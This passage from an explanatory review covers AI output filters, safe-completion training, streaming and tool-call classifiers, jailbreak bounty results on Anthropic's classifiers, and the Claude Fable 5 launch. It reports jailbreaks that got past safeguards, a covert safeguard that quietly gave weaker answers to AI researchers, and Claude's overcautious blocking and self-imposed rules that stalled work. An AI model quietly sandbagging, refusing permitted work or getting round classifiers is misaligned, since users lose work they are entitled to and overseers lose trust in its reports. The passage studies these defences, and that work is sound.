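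The most serious fault was in answers about self-harm. Reviewers found cases where the original answer included a crisis hotline or similar help and the replacement left it out. Hu and colleagues couldn't estimate how often this happened. Their two main measures didn't detect the omission, because an answer without a hotline number can still be safe and relevant. Once someone had noticed the fault, an operator could deal with it by requiring crisis information in every rewritten answer about self-harm.

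Rewriting also takes time, an average of 13.8 seconds when a language model made the two routing decisions and 0.47 seconds when probes made them. These times exclude generating the original answer and running both filter checks, so they don't show how long a user would wait. The researchers did not test fallback to a less capable model, which Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5.

### Training the model to give partial answers

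A developer that controls the generating model can try to get the same result without a rewriter. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made its behaviour sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a request for the electrical details of igniting firework material from a distance when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

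Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. To take invented numbers, complete instructions for a dangerous procedure might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the working details and points to a safe alternative might get 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to find something it can safely say.

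The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe on other prompts. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with concrete alternatives can get up to three points. But human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of that model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model.

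The remaining failures were milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole difference.

In an outside test of models that handle both images and text, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family produced safe completions more often than any other, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The prompts and measures differ from OpenAI's, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the behaviour may not carry over well to other kinds of request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method that leaves the model's decision to refuse in place and adjusts its activations so that the refusal includes an explanation and alternatives.

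Unlike rewriting, safe-completion training affects every answer, including those a filter would miss. But it can produce careful answers about dangerous subjects, and such answers are hard for filters to classify.

### Training the model to suit its filter

Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue that this can push the model's answers to just below the filter's threshold. Answers there look safe enough to pass, but a small classifier error is enough to reverse the decision in either direction.

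Their argument can be put in terms of the classifier's score $t$, where a higher score means that harm is more likely. The value of showing an answer, $U_0(t)$, falls as the score rises, while the value of blocking it, $U_1(t)$, rises. If the operator has set the threshold well, the two are equal there. The system always takes the better option, so its value is

$$U(t) = \max\{U_0(t), U_1(t)\}$$

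and this is lowest at the threshold. Ball and Haupt therefore reward the model for staying away from it. Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses the reward

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where $u$ is a separate score for the quality of the answer. A score of 0.55 adds 0.05 to the reward, and a score of 0.05 adds 0.45. So does a score of 0.95, which means that the method can reward an answer for being unmistakably harmful, on the assumption that the filter will block it.

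The researchers trained four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter, and had GPT-4.1 judge the combined system's outputs. Harmfulness fell for all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness score dropped from 0.19 to 0.04, with no significant change in helpfulness.

Several variants failed. Without the quality score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. With a weaker classifier as the filter, the 7-billion-parameter model became much less helpful. Another variant rewarded the model for giving more blatantly harmful answers whenever the prompt looked harmful, so that the filter could detect them more easily. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the filter missed some of those answers.

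That last result points to the main risk, which is that a model trained this way depends on its filter more than an ordinary one does. If the filter fails open, as Microsoft's can, the model's most harmful answers could go straight to the user. Ball and Haupt also warn that their reward could encourage harms on which the classifier is confidently wrong. They leave open what happens if an operator trains the model with one classifier and later switches to another. The training answers were at most 96 tokens long, far shorter than most chatbot answers.

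### Checking an answer while the model writes it

All the output-filter results so far depend on the filter reading the complete answer before the user does. When a service streams its answers, the filter has to classify them before they are complete. Amazon's cloud service, like Microsoft's, holds text back by default until the filter has scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

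A classifier trained on complete answers may do badly on partial ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) addresses this with 29,000 exchanges with labels for individual tokens, so that a classifier can learn where the harm begins. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. For example, a sentence that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but they will probably follow.

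To create training targets, they took the beginning of an answer, had four language models write four continuations each, and scored all 16 completed answers with an existing safety classifier. The target is the average score:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}(x,\, y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far, $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ one of the $M$ continuations and $\mathcal{O}$ the safety score of the result. If 12 of 16 continuations scored 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening word like "The" gets a low target even when the real answer later turns harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless.

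StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers on time, meaning by the end of the sentence that annotators marked as unsafe, and missed 4.9%. A version of Qwen3Guard built for streaming flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Even when the flag was on time, a user could have read the whole unsafe sentence. StreamGuard was trained on scores from another Qwen3Guard model, so it probably misses some of the same unsafe content.

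### When the model can act

Hu and colleagues tested only single chat exchanges, where an output filter can still prevent the harm. An agent may already have acted by the time the filter checks its answer.

Even an input check can come too late to stop a model from acting. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs input checks alongside the model by default to save time. OpenAI warns in the documentation that the model may already have used tools when a check raises an alarm. Developers can choose to finish the check before the agent starts, and OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

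A filter can also check each tool call before it runs, and Microsoft's preview filter for agents offers this option. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines this task as deciding whether the call is unsafe, given the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and, if available, a description of the tool. This differs from judging text. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer. A content classifier such as Llama Guard will judge the command by the surrounding words rather than by the fact that the deletion can't be undone.

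*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier for this job on pairs of agent histories that were identical up to the risky step, where one agent acted safely and the other didn't. On two sets of simulated attacks, the classifier reduced the average success rate by 77.3% relative to having no guard, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 percentage points. For example, a 30% attack success rate would fall to about 7%.

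An operator must also decide what the agent does after a filter flags one of its calls. According to OpenAI, its Guardrails software by default rejects the call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, though developers can make the agent stop. Continuing allows the agent to finish the rest of a legitimate task, but it also lets an agent following an attacker's instructions try another way to carry them out. For sensitive actions, developers can have the agent pause until a person approves the call. This is practical for cancelling a customer's order, but much less so for an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour.

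## Classifier cascades tested by expert attackers

Most of the experiments on filter placement used prompts written in advance, so nobody was rewording requests to get past the filter. Average accuracy on such prompts is a poor guide to how well a filter will resist a determined person. Suppose two classifiers each catch 99% of the harmful prompts in a test set. The first misses prompts more or less at random, while the second misses everything written in a particular style and catches the rest. Someone who needs ten separate answers to carry out a dangerous procedure would have to make about 1,000 attempts against the first classifier, but only ten against the second once they had found that style.

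In Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, which they define as strategies that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They expect vague or occasional answers to be of limited use to a beginner who wants to make a weapon, because the beginner needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

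### How Anthropic ran its first attack exercise

Red teaming means attacking a system at its owner's invitation. Anthropic organised its exercise with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. About 800 people applied. A language model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

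The participants received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many of the questions the attack got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total.

The researchers graded attackers' answers against answers to the same questions from a version of Claude without safety training. A language model turned the Claude answers into a checklist of important details, and a second one counted how many appeared in each attacker's answer. An attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. A criminal wouldn't get that help, and would have to test an answer by following it.

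Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from usage logs. They divided time into intervals and counted each one in which a participant sent a query, choosing the interval length to match the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore the low end of the estimate, although the whole range would be too high if people exaggerated their hours in the survey.

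### The classifiers they attacked

The system starts with a constitution, a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals but forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, then harmless and harmful answers to them. The researchers remove accidental refusals and multiply the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add attacks invented by a language model and a large number of harmless queries. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples instead of searching real traffic for rare ones, the method OpenAI's researchers used in 2022.

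Anthropic used these examples to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and also learns to block prompts meant to make the answer unintelligible on its own, because the output classifier doesn't see the prompt. After every token, the output classifier gives a new score for whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if any score passes the threshold.

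If $z_t$ is the output classifier's raw score at token $t$, its prediction during training is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k)$$

During training, $\omega$ rises steadily from 0, where $p_t$ is the current token's score, to 1, where $p_t$ is the highest score so far. The highest score matters in use because a single high score ends the answer. But training on it from the beginning can be unstable, since each example then corrects the classifier at only one token.

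### The prototype, the automated test and the public trial

Anthropic tested this design in three ways, and people often run the results together. The table keeps them apart.

| | Prototype | Automated test | Public trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | Not applicable | 3,700 hours |
| Subject | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Ten questions on chemical weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
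| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not given |

Participants attacking the prototype submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report answered more than five. Four reports answered the hardest question and over 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

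The partial successes were less serious than they may appear, because many of the answers that passed grading contained the right technical terms but no usable instructions. The researchers concluded that attackers had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, caused by a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag. The researchers didn't count this against the classifiers, but it would have helped a real attacker as much as a classifier failure.

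Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought an attack that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap. Sharma and colleagues roughly model how much such partial success would help an attacker. They assume that a step in a dangerous procedure succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a half-detailed one. The average success rate is then 77% per step, so the chance of completing ten steps falls from about 60% without safeguards to 7%. For 50 steps, they estimate that safeguards make success about 100,000 times less likely.

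The model assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step, but the researchers acknowledge that people can often recover from a mistake by asking another question. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for short procedures and for attackers who know enough to fill in what is missing.

The prototype was never a practical product, since it refused almost half of ordinary requests. It did allow a useful comparison of layers, however. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. (The first two figures are low because many participants had changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model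 didn't give the harmful answer.)

For the automated test, the researchers built a version that needed less compute, using a smaller model and a constitution with many more harmless categories. The 10,000 generated prompts included kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data. The fall from 86% to 4.4% measures how the classifiers handle a varied but fixed set of prompts. In about 1.2% of attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after it had revealed something harmful.

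This version needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. It refused about 19 more of the 5,000 conversations sampled, an increase that was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When the researchers used the same method with the prototype's broader subject, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the 0.38-point increase applies only to a filter for chemical weapons.

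The public trial ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did on the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. As with the prototype, an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could investigate accounts that triggered them repeatedly and retrain them against a new attack.

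Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty programme found only one universal jailbreak against the first system. That jailbreak apparently came from the public trial, because the prototype's bug bounty programme found none.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues began work on the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, by having people attack an updated version of the two-classifier design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail the unguarded model gave. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities, four of which got answers to all eight questions. Those who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

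Some attacks succeeded because each classifier saw only part of the exchange, and some prompts looked harmless until the model began to respond. The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. Only one attack on this version got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Checking answers with the larger model made the safeguards use about 50% more compute, so the researchers turned to a cascade.

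Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of evading the older classifiers to the test, its accuracy fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less.

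### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

In the first cascade, a small language model checked every exchange and sent about a tenth to a better classifier. The final version uses a probe for the first check because it needs very little extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion.

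Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for those sentences, even though they contain nothing harmful. The researchers instead give the prediction at token $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

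where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. A token with a score of 3 then gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening a low score at almost no cost, as long as it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a very high weight, so training corrects it strongly.

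The labels came from a larger classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, the best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed. This was better than the small language model from the first cascade and almost as good as the larger one, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Combining the probe with a language model

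When the probe's score passes a threshold, the service sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier doesn't overrule the probe. The system combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, or a probability of about 66%. A high probe score can therefore get an exchange blocked even if the classifier's score is mildly negative. In a simple cascade, where both stages have to flag the exchange, the classifier would have let it through.

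To check whether the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes, Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the attack attempts by suspiciousness. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The Haiku classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller language model's. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining the two language models helped only a little.

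This is good evidence that combining a language model with a probe works better than combining it with another language model, but weaker evidence that the probe and the language model miss attacks independently. The correlation measures how similarly two classifiers rank all attempts, including those both caught easily. They could rank the easy ones differently and still miss the same few attacks. The probe was also trained on another classifier's labels, so it may repeat some of that classifier's mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

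### How the four versions compare

The table shows the results of the attack exercises, the compute used relative to the older two-classifier system, and the share of ordinary traffic refused.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Compute | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
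| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. In a month of ordinary traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. Some of the saving came from the newer second-stage classifier and better software, which had already cut the compute needed for a single exchange classifier to about a third.

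Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first system. Most of that improvement probably didn't come from the new design, since their own version of the two-classifier system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final version refuses slightly more than the two before it.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail the unguarded model gave. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version were as vulnerable per query as the two-classifier system, there would be about a 12% chance that attackers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic had by then raised the top reward to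 $35,000 and replaced half of the questions, and the systems protected different Claude models.

The cascade of two language models shows the risk of relying on these figures alone. No attack found in its reward programme got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

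### Google's probes for Gemini

OpenAI uses probes against cyber abuse too, but Google DeepMind has published much more detail about its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that check prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes must handle prompts of up to a million tokens, which can contain an entire collection of programs.

Long prompts defeated the simplest probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, because a few harmful sentences among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code barely change the average. The researchers' preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

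The table shows how often four classifiers made mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, worked from written instructions.

| | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed | Attacks disguised by a language model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple average | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
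| Probe, highest window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The new design almost eliminated the weakness on long prompts but hardly helped with disguised ones. The paper states that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

Google's cascade works differently from Anthropic's. The probe passes low-scoring prompts and flags high-scoring ones without using another classifier. Only the uncertain prompts in between, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors is within the margin of uncertainty. The result also depends on how the researchers chose thresholds, since they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the share of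 attacks missed.

Google's probes have higher miss rates than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that they are worse. The two cover different subjects, and Google's probes check only the prompt, while Anthropic's also check the answer. The findings have already helped Google deploy probes in Gemini.

### How long deployed safeguards last against government experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacks safeguards built by several companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, however, experts took 40 times longer to find such a jailbreak in one model than in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

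This is close to the best test of whether the impossibility theorems matter in practice. A 40-fold increase suggests that better safeguards were still making attacks much harder. But the figure comes from comparing only two models, from 2024 and 2025, and the institute reports increases only for certain models and kinds of request.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies attributes the improvement to companies' effort and investment. It doesn't happen automatically as models become more capable. He describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer who runs an exercise on biological weapons therefore learns very little about how the same model would handle requests for help with fraud.

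### What a number of hours can establish

Anthropic's total of thousands of hours includes the time of everyone who took part, even people who made no progress, so it doesn't measure the same thing as an expert's five hours. A single attacker needs only enough time to find one method, which was 30 hours for the high-risk vulnerability in the final version.

A test in which nobody succeeds only limits how easy success can be for people like the participants. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would be compatible with a rate as high as one every 1,600 hours or so (at 95% confidence). The rate isn't constant, because people learn as they go. If Anthropic had ended its public trial after five days, it could have reported that nobody had got the model to answer all eight questions.

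The participants also differ from the people Anthropic is worried about. Anthropic selected the first group partly for their ethics, and they could collect their reward once an answer was half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to improve it. A well-funded group might keep going for months. But the participants had an advantage in knowing how the system worked and receiving feedback on their answers. It is hard to know which of these differences matters more.

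A test result also applies only to the version tested. Changing a threshold to reduce refusals can let new attacks through, and so can a software error like the one in the prototype. Cunningham and colleagues found more such errors during development and recommend testing the complete service as well as the classifiers. They also recommend regular human attack exercises, because developers who rely only on automated tests may end up with classifiers that do well only on those tests.

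## What happened in public use

Attack exercises measure how hard a system is to misuse, but almost all participants are trying to break it. Most chatbot users have no such aim, and only public use tests the classifiers on large numbers of their requests. It also shows how people react when a filter blocks them without good reason.

The main example from 2026 is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for general use without strong safeguards, because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It gave only a small group of approved organisations access to the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

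### A launch with most of biology blocked

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers cover three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model). When a classifier fires, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach, partly because of a test involving a virus used in gene therapy. The new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised software did, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore temporarily sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this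 would stop many harmless requests. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

According to the company's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers reported for their probe-based system, because a session can include dozens of exchanges and the new classifiers cover many more subjects.

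### What users ran into

Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Mediafax's *Noul model AI lansat de Anthropic a stârnit revoltă printre utilizatori*, citing NBC News, reports that Fable 5 also avoided questions about cancer research and declined to give opinions on Elon Musk or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before. He praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

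Anecdotes like these don't show how often the classifiers flag harmless questions. An unnamed tester measured this in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. The tester sent each question separately to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
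| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's classifiers. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject. The rates for individual subjects are more useful, even with such small samples. If the classifier had blocked only 80% of school biology questions like these, the chance of 15 blocks in a row would have been less than 4%. Fable 5 also blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasizes, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

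Most of the blocks that the tester describes as misfires probably resulted from Anthropic's decision to block almost everything in biology, not from classifier errors. A more accurate classifier with the same policy would still have blocked the giraffe question.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%. If 4% of all sessions touched on biology or chemistry and every one of them fell back, the overall rate would be 4%, but a biology teacher would get a fallback every time. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how often fallbacks affect people who work in a blocked subject.

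Some users may also have had trouble working out what had triggered a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its stored memory of the user. A doctor could therefore send a harmless message and be blocked because of something in an attached document. In the tester's setup, which used Anthropic's programming tool, a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents.

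### A restriction users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard, which covered work on developing advanced AI models. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. When the system detected such work, Fable 5 gave a weaker answer without telling the user, rather than refusing or falling back to Opus. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the possible methods included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's behaviour through its internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

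*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement containing Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which allowed the company to release it quickly with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because an attacker learns much less from a plausible but weaker answer than from an error message like the one Microsoft's filter sends.

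Legitimate users also learn less. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was unclear, the model made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard took effect, and so can't appeal against the safeguard's decision. Outsiders can't easily measure how often the safeguard makes mistakes. The tester with the exam questions could count blocks only because each one produced an error message. The estimate of 0.03% comes from Anthropic, and users had no practical way to check it.

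The policy drew fierce criticism, even from people who usually sympathise with Anthropic's concern for safety. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hampering everyone else who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly.

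Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did in biology. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that visible safeguards have to be broader, but the company didn't say how large the increase would be. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

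The distrust lasted much longer than the hidden restriction. In November, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* describes a complaint from Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who also had a contract with Anthropic. He made a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that he attributed some of the complaints to Claude's excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may create extra rules and keep applying them after they stop being useful.

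Anthropic's tests lend this some support. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, the November version of the model, which reports that the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research problems. But Anthropic had openly limited the model's gains in some AI research skills during training, such as improving the architecture of language models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company put the model's performance in those areas roughly level with Opus 5.5.

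A user whose project stalled therefore could not easily tell which of several possible explanations was right. Asking Claude doesn't help. Soha quotes the software founder Drew Breunig, who points out that chatbots almost always apologise when challenged, even if they made the right choice. He also thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI.

### The suspension and a stricter cyber classifier

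On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to restrict access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

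The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Before the launch, a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The Amazon method is consistent with that result because it was much narrower than a universal jailbreak. But it shows that the absence of a universal jailbreak guarantees little about smaller gaps or how a government will respond to one.

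Anthropic argues that this gap was minor. In its tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

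The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier performs against unreported ones. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. If the company is right that weaker models could do the same things, the classifier interrupted programmers more often while adding very little protection.

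Anthropic describes such false alarms as part of a "safety margin". It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material, and reaching anything dangerous takes a much more effective jailbreak. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The company also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The four criteria are how much capability the user gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion. But a company that wants to keep its model on the market has an interest in low scores, so the scale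 would be more convincing if someone else did the scoring.

### Fewer biology blocks

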